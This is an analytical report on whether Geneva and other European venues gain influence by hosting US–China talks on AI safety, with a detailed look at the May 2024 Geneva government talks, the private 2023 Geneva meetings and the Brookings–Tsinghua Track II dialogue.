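# Geneva and other European venues for US–China talks on AI: does hosting give influence?

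## What hosting means, and where the United States and China have met on AI

The United States and China lead the world in building advanced AI, and their governments are rivals. Since 2023 American and Chinese officials, scientists and company experts have met many times to discuss the risks of AI, including terrorists using it for cyberattacks or biological weapons, armed forces trusting it with decisions to kill, and developers losing control of their systems. Several of the meetings took place in Europe. Company experts and later government delegations went to Geneva, and groups of Chinese and Western scientists met near Oxford, in Venice and in London. By late 2026 the two governments were holding their official AI talks in each other's countries.

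Whether a European host gains influence from such meetings depends on what "hosting" means, because the word covers several jobs. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) names the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research group FAR.AI, as the host of the September 2024 meeting in Venice. But the building belonged to the philanthropist Nicolas Berggruen, according to a news report by Tobin, and Italy controlled the border. In this report, the "host" is the state or institution on whose ground a meeting takes place, and the "organiser" is the body that chooses the participants, sets the programme and usually pays. The organiser in Venice was the Safe AI Forum, with Berggruen's think tank, the Berggruen Institute, as its partner.

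### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify meetings by the participants' official standing, usually under a scheme described by NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. In Track I, governments talk to each other through diplomats, ministers or heads of state. Track 1.5 brings together outside experts and serving officials, who attend in a private capacity. Two American think tanks, one after the other, ran a Track 1.5 dialogue with China on nuclear weapons between 2004 and 2019. Track II involves experts and former officials who do not speak for a government. They can speak candidly and suggest new ideas but cannot make commitments. The Oslo Accords of 1993 between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization grew out of Track II talks.

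In practice the tracks overlap. Burgess and Burgess (2010) describe in *Conducting Track II Peacemaking* how Sant'Egidio, a Catholic lay organisation, began with informal contacts between Mozambique's government and its rebels and ended up running the peace talks by the rules of official diplomacy. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than American participants have to theirs, which may limit what the Chinese participants can say and affect how others interpret it.

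American experts, too, have contact with officials. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes unofficial talks on military AI that coincided with the first official US–China AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. The American team at the unofficial talks had met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to meet them again afterwards.

### What a third party can control

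The term "good offices" refers to a third country's help in settling a dispute. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Good offices* (2026) applies it to everything from hosting a conference to full mediation. A narrower definition is more useful for asking about influence. It covers help such as providing rooms and security and passing messages, but not proposing terms. A third party that takes part in the talks and may propose terms is a mediator. The Swiss department makes a similar distinction within its broader definition. It "facilitates" when it brings the parties to the table but stays out of the dialogue, and "mediates" when it also works on the content.

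Supporting a negotiation can involve several jobs, listed here from least to most influence over the outcome: lending rooms, choosing participants, setting the agenda, chairing, drafting the text and proposing terms. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2025) grades its own services similarly in a brochure. It separates the host state's role from mediation work, which it ranks from dialogue and facilitation up to lead mediation.

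Whoever provides the rooms controls the building, and the host country controls visas and policing, so either can stop a meeting. Guest and colleagues recall that visa trouble kept some scientists away from the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings of Western and Soviet scientists on nuclear arms. But these powers don't allow a host to put a topic on the agenda or a sentence in the text.

Choosing whom to invite gives an organiser much more say, at least in private dialogues. In official talks, an organiser can generally choose which governments to invite, but each government picks its own delegation. For private dialogues, Guest and colleagues advise organisers to pick people who have good connections to the groups the dialogue hopes to influence and who will look past official positions. A guest list can also tilt a meeting unintentionally. Besides China and the United States, India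 is the only one of the ten countries producing the most AI research that is not a clear US ally, so an organiser who adds third-country experts for balance may leave the Chinese side feeling outnumbered. Funding matters too. Pugwash seems to have lost credibility in the United States because much of its funding came from Cyrus Eaton, whom many saw as biased towards communism.

The agenda limits what a meeting can produce. Guest and colleagues recommend a narrow one, on catastrophic accidents with advanced AI, with little discussion of military uses, because talk of national security tends to bring out rivalry. The Thailand group instead worked on weapons. The drawback of the narrow agenda is that it leaves little room for the subject on which Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, they agreed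 that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons.

A chair decides who speaks, when to split a deadlocked group into smaller ones, and when to point out that two people are talking past each other. The organiser usually arranges interpretation, which also matters. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who joined the unofficial military talks around 2020, told DefenseScoop that the two sides misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until both put their definitions in print. The Chinese might say "platform" where the Americans said "system". The organiser also sets the rule on confidentiality. Guest and colleagues favour the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

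Writing the first draft of a statement is valuable because everyone else edits that draft. Public accounts are often vague about who wrote it. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the scientists in London drafted and signed their statement over three days, which leaves open whether they started from scratch or from the organiser's text. A host can also influence the text by taking part in the meeting. Tobin reports that the president of the Berggruen Institute took part in the Venice meeting and signed its statement.

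Official talks may have no joint text for anyone to draft. Each government can brief the press or publish its own summary, known as a readout, and the accounts need not match. After the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more broadly for AI to remain under human control.

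A mediator works openly on the substance of the talks and proposes terms. Switzerland did this in Mozambique, where the government and the opposition asked for help in 2016 and reached a peace agreement in August 2019. However, in its guidance on mediation, the United Nations (2012) calls the parties' political will the determining factor for success. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* identifies the Shaikh Group, a professional mediation body, as the leader of the private Geneva meetings of 2023, but the group's line of work is not evidence that it proposed terms to anyone there.

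### Two senses of "neutral"

"Neutral" can describe a state or a place. A state is neutral in law when it keeps out of other countries' wars and out of military alliances, as Switzerland does. A neutral venue only has to belong to neither party. Italy and Britain are members of NATO, the military alliance that the United States leads, so Venice and Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, are neutral only as venues. The scientists first met at Ditchley Park, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

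Guest and colleagues' third concern is perception. They want a place that nobody sees as giving one side more symbolic control, and they suggest Singapore or Switzerland, which have fairly good relations with both governments. An English country house is a weaker choice than Geneva by that measure, yet prominent Chinese scientists came to a meeting at one, and the same series later met in Beijing and Shanghai, which are not neutral. Other negotiators also accept venues that are not neutral. Swissinfo notes that in the year when Switzerland hosted Biden and Vladimir Putin, talks on the American withdrawal from Afghanistan took place in Qatar, and that a growing number of non-neutral actors now offer to mediate.

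### The meetings

Some of these meetings produced a signed text, and others left almost nothing. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* summarises the Financial Times report that first disclosed the private Geneva talks. The scientists' series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), publishes statements. The policy archive AGORA describes two of them, in *IDAIS-Oxford Statement (2023)* (2023) and *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* (2024). IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* mentions the Shanghai meeting. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) records that FAR AI organised the first dialogue with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and the Ditchley Foundation.

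A UK government announcement (2023) covers the wider summit at Bletchley Park, which included many other governments. The official contacts of 2026 are known mainly from officials' remarks and press reports, including AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CBS News reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes "super intelligence", or SI, as the Trump administration's preferred term for the technology.

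| Date | Place | Track | Organiser | Published result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Geneva | II | Shaikh Group | None known | Il Sole 24 Ore |
| October 2023 | Geneva | II | Shaikh Group | None known | Il Sole 24 Ore |
| October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | II | FAR AI, with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation | Statement on registering, auditing and shutting down advanced AI | AGORA |
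| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, England | I, many governments | UK government | Bletchley Declaration | UK government |
| November 2023 | Near San Francisco | I | The two governments | Agreement to hold official AI talks | DefenseScoop |
| March 2024 | Beijing | II | Safe AI Forum | Statement on "red lines" for AI | Tsinghua University |
| May 2024 | Geneva | I | The two governments | No joint text | DefenseScoop |
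| May 2024 | Thailand | II | Not named | None known | DefenseScoop |
| 6–8 September 2024 | Venice | II | Safe AI Forum, with the Berggruen Institute | Statement on AI safety as a global public good | AGORA |
| November 2024 | Lima | I | The two governments | Agreement on human control of nuclear weapons | TAG24 |
| July 2025 | Shanghai | II | Safe AI Forum, with two Shanghai institutes | Call for cooperation to keep AI controllable | IDAIS |
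| 13–15 May 2026 | Beijing | I | The two governments | Agreement to start an AI dialogue | AI Safety in China |
| By 3 June 2026 | London | II | Safe AI Forum, with an Oxford University institute | Declaration on AI-enabled attacks | Tsinghua University |
| September 2026 | United States, at trade talks | I | The two governments | Chinese statement that a first AI dialogue took place | Global Times |
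| September 2026 | Washington | I | The two governments | Agreement on a channel for AI incidents | CBS News |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | I | The two governments | US account of an agreement on military AI | AsiaOne |

The list omits some unofficial meetings. According to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review, Chinese and Western groups had held a dozen Track 1.5 and Track II discussions since 2023. Among those listed above, five of the eight Track II meetings took place in Europe, compared with only one of the seven meetings that the two governments held alone.

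### A test of influence

People who attend a meeting often believe afterwards that it mattered, and hosts have good reason to agree. A stricter test is whether the agenda, the text or later policy would have been different if the meeting had been held elsewhere or organised by someone else.

An anonymous participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that without earlier Track II dialogues, AI would probably not have been among the results of the Biden–Xi summit of November 2023. If that is right, unofficial talks changed official ones, and their organisers may deserve credit. But it does not show that the host countries had any influence, since the same people could presumably have had the same conversations in Singapore.

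IDAIS allows a rough comparison of venues because its location has changed while the people running it have stayed much the same, but the meetings were also held years apart. The 2023 statement from near Oxford called for registration and audits of advanced AI, while the 2026 statement from London focused on cyberattacks and biological misuse. Both meetings were in England, so the host country cannot explain the difference.

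Opinions about what hosting brings fall into four groups. People who see diplomacy mainly as a contest of power tend to think a venue gives the host no say, because the parties decide what to discuss and could do it anywhere. Professional mediators are more likely to think a neutral venue allows meetings that would otherwise not happen. People who run private dialogues tend to think influence comes from the organiser's control over the agenda and the text; Fynn Heide, who wrote the 2023 guide with Guest and Aird, now heads the Safe AI Forum. Host governments like to think that each meeting adds to their standing. The Swiss foreign ministry takes roughly this view when it lists its reputation among the reasons to offer good offices.

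## The view that a venue gives no say: the official talks in Geneva, May 2024

The most sceptical view of hosting is that the host supplies rooms and police while the two governments settle everything else between themselves. The best evidence for this view is the first official US–China meeting on AI, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Americans and Chinese made the decisions behind it together in California, Bangkok and Beijing, as far as anyone can trace them.

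### From Woodside to Geneva

The mandate for the talks came from Biden and Xi, who met in November 2023 at Woodside, California. AI was one of three subjects on which they reached an agreement. The others were contact between the two armed forces and China's export of chemicals used to make fentanyl, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed serious about wanting a line between the capitals for AI emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). But Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese leaders felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process.

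Diplomats spent the next six months arranging the meeting. Sullivan scheduled it with the Chinese during a visit to Bangkok in January 2024, according to Swissinfo's *Geneva to host US-China talks on the risks of AI*. In April Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, discussed AI with Wang in Beijing, and CNBC Africa's *UPDATE 1-US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* dates the agreement to hold formal talks to that conversation. The two reports differ on when the talks were agreed, perhaps because Sullivan settled the principle and Blinken the details. No third country is reported to have had a part in arranging them.

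It is not known why the US and China chose Geneva. Keaten (2024), in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*, reported from the city for the Associated Press on the day of the talks and could not find a clear reason. The report mentions some things that made Geneva a natural choice. The city presents itself as a centre of diplomacy, and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency based there, was about to hold its yearly conference on AI. The agency's head was American, and her predecessor was Chinese. None of this shows that anyone in Switzerland proposed the meeting or offered anything to host it.

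The agenda is more revealing, because the two governments described it differently the day before the talks. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (Watson, 2024) described talks on "risk and safety". A senior official told reporters, including Radio Free Asia, that the talks would emphasize advanced systems and their technical risks. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), China's foreign ministry said the two sides had agreed to discuss the technological risks of AI, global governance, and "other issues of respective concern". The last item could cover almost anything, including American limits on the sale of advanced computer chips to China.

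US officials also said before the meeting that their policies would not be up for negotiation, CNBC Africa reports. They wanted no "deliverables", meaning agreed results that a government can announce, and described the day as an exchange of views to prepare for later rounds. So before the talks began, the two governments had sharply limited what the meeting could achieve and had not resolved their disagreement about the agenda. Anyone who had resolved it beforehand would have had real influence over the substance of the talks, but as far as is known, nobody had that job.

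### Seven hours in a hotel

The talks lasted seven hours in a Geneva hotel, with roughly nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times. The hotel's coffee machine broke down, but no other effect of the venue on the talks is recorded.

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Chhabra was the senior director for technology and national security, and Center was the acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The other members came from the White House, the State Department and the Department of Commerce. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. His colleagues came from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's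 foreign affairs office.

*Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, points out that the officials were mid-level. Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants, although the Americans had told reporters that they would raise Chinese military uses of AI. The US Department of Commerce, which runs the export controls on chips, did attend. The Chinese could therefore complain about the controls to the people who administered them, though those people had no authority to offer anything.

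Neither government mentioned a Swiss official, a UN official or an outside chair. According to the Chinese account, Yang, Center and Chhabra chaired the meeting jointly. A third party can gain influence by doing jobs such as choosing participants or drafting a text. The two governments either did each of these jobs themselves or left it undone.

### Two accounts of one meeting

No joint statement followed, and China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that nobody had expected one. Each government published its own readout the next day. The White House (2024) published the American one. Yang's department posted the Chinese one on a social media account it runs, and Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated it in full. A slightly different English version, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental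 dialogue on AI* (2024), is on the Chinese government's website.

| Point | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the event | A meeting on AI risk and safety | First meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| Leaders named | Chhabra and Center | Yang, Center and Chhabra |
| Mandate | The presidents' wish to convene government experts on the risks of advanced AI | The "important consensus" of the two presidents, not spelled out |
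| Tone | Candid and constructive | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Subjects | Each side's approach to safety and risk management | Risks, global governance, economic and social uses, other concerns |
| International rules | Building global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A global framework, with the UN in the leading role |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | US restrictions on China in AI |
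| The other side's complaint | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| View attributed to both sides at the meeting | None | AI brings both opportunities and risks |
| What comes next | Keeping lines of communication open | Carrying out the presidents' consensus |

Each government published its own grievance and left out the other's. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) notes that the White House did not explain what misuse it had in mind. It may have been referring to the senior official's complaint, in the briefing before the talks, that China was deploying AI in military and other national security work in ways that harmed the United States and its allies.

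The Chinese complaint is easier to identify. By then the Commerce Department had limited China's access to the advanced chips that AI developers need, and in August 2023 Biden had signed an order restricting American investment in Chinese AI. In the Geopolitechs translation, China took a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure". The Chinese government's own English site uses "repression" instead of "pressure", which sounds angrier. China-US Focus reports that the Chinese delegates also wanted the United States to reverse the tightening limits and suggested joint AI research projects, which American officials were likely to resist.

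According to the Chinese readout, China called for the UN to lead on AI governance. Although Geneva is home to many UN agencies, China's delegates would almost certainly have said the same in Singapore. China was taking that position in UN negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, a set of principles for digital technology, partly to keep American companies and the American government from dominating the rules.

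The readouts also leave out at least one subject that reportedly came up. According to The Japan Times, officials from both sides stressed that they wanted to prevent a computer from setting off a nuclear war. Neither government mentioned nuclear weapons afterwards, perhaps because neither wanted to publicise a point still under discussion. The presidents made a statement on it in November. Readouts contain what each government wanted its public and its rival to read, so they are weak evidence of how the seven hours of talks went.

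### Why the talks produced so little

Several Americans have since tried to explain the result, in different ways. Center blames Chinese intentions. In a September 2026 radio interview, WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, he said that the Americans took the presidents' mandate seriously while the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". He found the Chinese professional and courteous, but thought they had chosen not to take the risks seriously. Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a similar account, in which the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls.

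Sullivan is more inclined to think the Chinese meant what they said. He told the newspaper that the Chinese were less focused than the Americans on building AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every area, so talk of losing control of such systems struck them as abstract. They also tend to see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was as uninterested in the most advanced AI, or as ignorant of its dangers, as it claimed. All three men worked for the same administration, but they disagree about whether China was being tactical or sincere.

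Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, puts more of the blame on preparation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded in July, he called the talks "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". He said the two sides came with different expectations of the agenda and what the meeting would achieve. Hass had left government years earlier, so his account is second-hand. It also seems to clash with China-US Focus, which describes months of preparation. But both could be right if the diplomats spent most of those months agreeing to meet and little time agreeing on what to discuss. The mismatched announcements of 13 May fit that reading. So does Center's remark that the meeting was meant to try to frame an agenda, which Hass thinks diplomats should finish doing before the delegations meet.

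A third explanation is that the two sides sent delegations with different expertise and aims. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also describe a mismatch between politics and technology, and recommend that both countries send senior officials and technical experts.

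The official lists only partly support this. Yang was a specialist in relations with America, but China also sent people from its science ministry, its industry ministry and its internet regulator. The American leaders held national security and diplomatic posts. The lists name institutions but few people, so Singer may still be right about who did the talking.

Poor preparation is the best supported of the three explanations, because the announcements issued before the talks already show the mismatch, and nobody wrote them to excuse a disappointing result. Center's version is probably partly true but too flattering to his own side. The briefing and the readout both show that the American delegation also came with a complaint about China, and China had said publicly beforehand that it would discuss more than technical risk.

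### The missing Chinese side

All these verdicts are American, and most come from people with a reason to defend the Biden administration's diplomacy or to advise its successor. No Chinese participant seems to have published an account in English. The Chinese state-run press adds little to the foreign ministry's readout. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) repeats the readout and cites observers who praised China's attitude as responsible.

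Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told the South China Morning Post (2024) on the day of the talks that he thought China wanted to look like a responsible power. He also thought it expected to gain insight and influence from international discussions of AI even if the United States did not want to cooperate. If so, China could have got much of what it wanted without any agreement, and may have seen the meeting as less of a failure.

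A Chinese delegate might also deny that raising export controls meant changing the subject. If one country limits the other's access to chips and then asks it to discuss limits on advanced AI, the two can look like parts of one policy. A 2026 opinion piece in Chinese state media made a similar argument, claiming that the United States had confused AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who thinks that export controls belong in the two countries' economic talks, mentions the piece in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*.

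Chinese views of the risks have also changed since 2024. After the presidents' meeting in May 2026, AI Safety in China summarised an article warning that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and other security problems. Center also thinks that more Chinese researchers now take such risks seriously. He says that China now has several capable models of its own, too, which gives it confidence. These changes took place inside China and would matter to a second meeting wherever it was held.

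### What Switzerland did

Very little is known about what the Swiss did. Swissinfo, the international service of the country's public broadcaster, covered the talks in advance and quoted an American official but no Swiss one. The Associated Press also quoted no Swiss official in its reports on the day of the talks and the day after. Neither readout mentions the Swiss government, though both give the place as Geneva, Switzerland. Swiss authorities presumably admitted the Chinese delegation and helped with security, but the public record does not show whether they did anything more, such as carrying messages beforehand.

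On this evidence, Switzerland provided only the most modest kind of good offices. It may have provided less, since anyone who pays can rent hotel rooms. Nobody has reported that the two governments asked for any other Swiss diplomatic services.

None of the explanations for the disappointing result involves the location, which further supports the landlord view. If Center is right, China had decided on its approach before the talks. If Sullivan is right, the two governments had different beliefs about where AI was heading, and a day of talks was unlikely to change them. A host could not have fixed Singer's problem of mismatched teams either, since each government picked its own delegation.

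Earlier US–China dialogues failed for similar reasons. Kimmel lists political crises, such as the one that followed House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, emergency lines that one side did not answer, and promises that neither side could enforce, but does not list the location of the talks. Kimmel also asked Americans who had taken part in official dialogues with China to rate twelve possible subjects for talks on AI safety. They gave only two a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. With such low odds on most subjects, even a very skilful host would have had little opportunity to help the talks progress.

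Hass's explanation is the exception, because a third party can help with poor preparation. A trusted go-between could have visited both capitals in the spring of 2024, compared the two lists of subjects and told each side that the other had a different meeting in mind. But this is the work of a facilitator or mediator, who does not need to host the talks. A Swiss diplomat could have done it for a meeting in Singapore.

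### What one meeting can prove

Defenders of the Geneva talks reply that critics are judging them by the wrong standard, because a first meeting may be meant only to open a channel. The American official who briefed reporters said so in advance, and Manoj Harjani, who wrote the RSIS commentary, argued a week after the talks that they had set an important precedent at a time of tense relations. Sullivan (2026) made the same case in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. He conceded that the session had produced no significant results, but called holding it an important step and wrote that both sides had identified areas of risk that needed more work.

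This is a fair point about May 2024, but the channel did not stay open. In June 2024 Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for digital policy, said that Washington wanted to continue the dialogue. Yet Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* noted that Geneva was still the only official round on AI two years later, when presidents Trump and Xi prepared to meet in Beijing. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to take up the dialogue and found little interest. Harjani had warned in 2024 that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. So the defence may justify the meeting, but it does not show that hosting gave Switzerland influence. A change of government in Washington left the channel idle, and Switzerland could not keep it going.

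The other reply is that the two governments kept the Swiss out of the room, so the talks cannot show what a more active host would have achieved. They are good evidence that a host who provides only a place has no say over the substance, but poor evidence that hosting never brings influence, because nobody tried the alternatives. Governments can ask a host for help with an agenda or a text, but as far as anyone knows, these two did not. One might answer that the landlord view's real point is that great powers will rarely ask. A single meeting cannot establish that, though it may well be true of official talks between the United States and China.

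Little in the public record suggests that Geneva also mattered before the meeting began, by giving both governments a place they could accept, though this is possible. Biden had received Xi in California six months earlier. Officials had agreed to hold the talks when Blinken visited Beijing only weeks beforehand, and they could probably have held them there too.

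## The view that a neutral venue makes meetings possible: private dialogues in Geneva

A host with no say in the talks could still matter if the participants would not have met anywhere else. This argument fits private dialogues better than official ones, because a government can send its diplomats to the rival's capital, while a scientist at an AI company can decline an invitation there and may have good reasons to.

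### Why people might stay at home

A few days in Geneva are easier to explain at home than a few days in the rival's capital, because people go to Geneva for all sorts of conferences. Guest and colleagues warn that some observers may treat participants in a US–China dialogue as disloyal, which could damage their careers and credibility. This happened to several people associated with the Pugwash conferences, and President Lyndon Johnson's administration kept its distance from those conferences for fear that opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges. If a third country admits both groups, neither also needs visas from the other's government.

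AI companies also have secrets to protect. Guest and colleagues point out that a company may refuse to send staff who could let slip how to build more capable systems. That could happen at any venue, but travelling to the rival's country probably increases the worry. A former American official who joined the unofficial talks in Thailand told DefenseScoop that someone at every meeting surely has the job of collecting information on the American participants.

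Keeping the meeting, or at least the names and remarks, private helps with some of this. The same former official recalled a discussion of acceptable error rates in which a Chinese official proposed a 75% safety level. When the Americans objected, the Chinese official asked whether the harm was "one dead American". He may have been joking. The dialogue continued, but it might not have if newspapers had printed the remark the next day.

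Deniability works even when everyone knows that a meeting took place, because a government can disown whatever the participants said. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, defended the idea in a podcast that Brookings recorded in Geneva in 2026. He said that officials rarely have time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies. Outsiders can explore where two countries' policies might overlap while the governments keep "total deniability" and remain free to take up an idea or walk away. He compared this with the UN expert groups on cybersecurity in which he had worked for years, whose conclusions governments are equally free to ignore. Edelman hoped that unofficial participants would bring better ideas, though he did not claim that they have better access than diplomats.

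Deniability is a good argument for unofficial talks but not for holding them in Geneva, because it comes from the participants' unofficial status, which would be the same in Beijing. Meeting in a third country also helps protect participants from accusations that they have gone over to the other side, which matters most to people whose employers or colleagues would mind.

### The undisclosed meetings of 2023

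Staff from the American AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere went to Geneva for private talks in July and October 2023. The Financial Times first reported the meetings in January 2024, after speaking to several people with direct knowledge of them. The reports that soon followed in India, Italy, South Korea and the United States are all based on the newspaper's story, so they don't count as separate sources. No participant seems to have published a fuller account since.

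Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions supplied the Chinese participants. According to Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024), the big Chinese developers ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. Google DeepMind was briefed on the talks but did not attend either. The headline in Il Sole 24 Ore, which describes a summit between American and Chinese companies, is therefore misleading, because the companies there met Chinese academics and state-backed experts. It is unknown whether the Chinese companies were invited, so their absence could reflect the organiser's choice or their own caution. If they turned down an invitation, a neutral venue was not enough to bring them to the talks.

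Reports differ on whether governments only knew about the talks or also supported them. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the organisers briefed American, British and Chinese officials before the meetings, and Asia Business Daily also says all three governments knew in advance. Firstpost writes that the talks had the officials' support. All these versions seem to go back to one anonymous negotiator, and it is safer to conclude only that the governments knew in advance. None of the reports says that the Swiss government knew about the private meetings in Switzerland, although Britain, which was preparing to host the Bletchley Park summit, apparently did.

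The Shaikh Group, which mostly works on the Middle East and North Africa, brought the participants together. Its founder, Salman Shaikh, told the Financial Times that the group saw an opportunity to gather key American and Chinese actors (Cohen 2024, *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*). He said its main aim was to underscore the vulnerabilities, risks and opportunities that come with the wide use of AI models around the world, so the organiser had a theme of its own. It is unclear from the accounts who paid, who chaired or why the group picked Geneva.

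Few details of the talks are public. The participants discussed misinformation and threats to social cohesion, investment in safety research, technical cooperation and policy proposals. They hoped to find a scientific way to build more advanced AI safely. One of them told the Financial Times that international standards on AI safety would be impossible without agreement among "this set of actors". That is a large claim, because the group included none of China's leading AI companies. The participants planned further meetings on technical ways to make AI systems respect each society's laws and values, but it is not clear whether these took place. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Tsinghua declined to comment. The Chinese embassy in London said only that China supported efforts to discuss AI governance.

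The coverage helps explain why the participants wanted privacy. Cohen's article in the Daily Caller, a conservative American news site, describes the companies as meeting covertly with people from "CCP-backed" (Chinese Communist Party) Tsinghua. An American company that expected such headlines had good reason to avoid a public event in Beijing. But the participants kept the first meeting out of the press for about six months by staying quiet, and they could have stayed quiet about a meeting in another city too.

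### The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua

A longer-running dialogue offers better evidence, because its organisers now discuss it openly. It began in October 2019 and covers AI in national security, especially weapons. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, name its founders as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general. The organisers are Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), where both Xiao and Zhu work. The two sides, not a mediator, choose the venue, topics, format and participants. They held two rounds a year even when relations were at their worst, and all their in-person meetings took place in third countries.

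Hass and Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who leads the American team, write in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that the teams met quietly in "neutral countries". The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, funded the meetings. The teams kept them quiet partly to help the two governments gain enough confidence to discuss AI directly.

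The organisers kept the dialogue from the public but not from those governments. According to Xiao and Zhu, they invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. Chris Meserole, who helped to start the dialogue at Brookings, said at a public event in January 2025 that the teams agreed at the outset to avoid publicity and published nothing for the first few years (Brookings transcript, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States*, 2025). He thinks this helped to build trust. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names 17 people on the Chinese team and mentions a few important members who still prefer to stay anonymous.

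The teams developed several ways of getting past set speeches. One was for each side to write memos, before the early rounds, on how it thought AI systems could fail. Meserole found these especially useful. The memos made it harder for each side to believe that the other didn't understand the dangers. When both sides believe that, both have an excuse to rush unsafe systems into service.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a war-gaming expert at the Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios in which an AI system causes an accident and the players cannot tell which country is to blame. At the in-person rounds, she could put Americans and Chinese on the same team. The two sides also worked on a glossary, for which Tsinghua had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42. The experts reached a joint interpretation of 25. For the first six, they compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published instead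 of looking for a definition both could accept.

In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 rounds. The organisers have published the locations of at least four. The ninth took place in Munich in February 2024, and the twelfth was held there a year later. Michael Sellitto, a policy director at Anthropic, chaired one of the twelfth round's sessions, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025).

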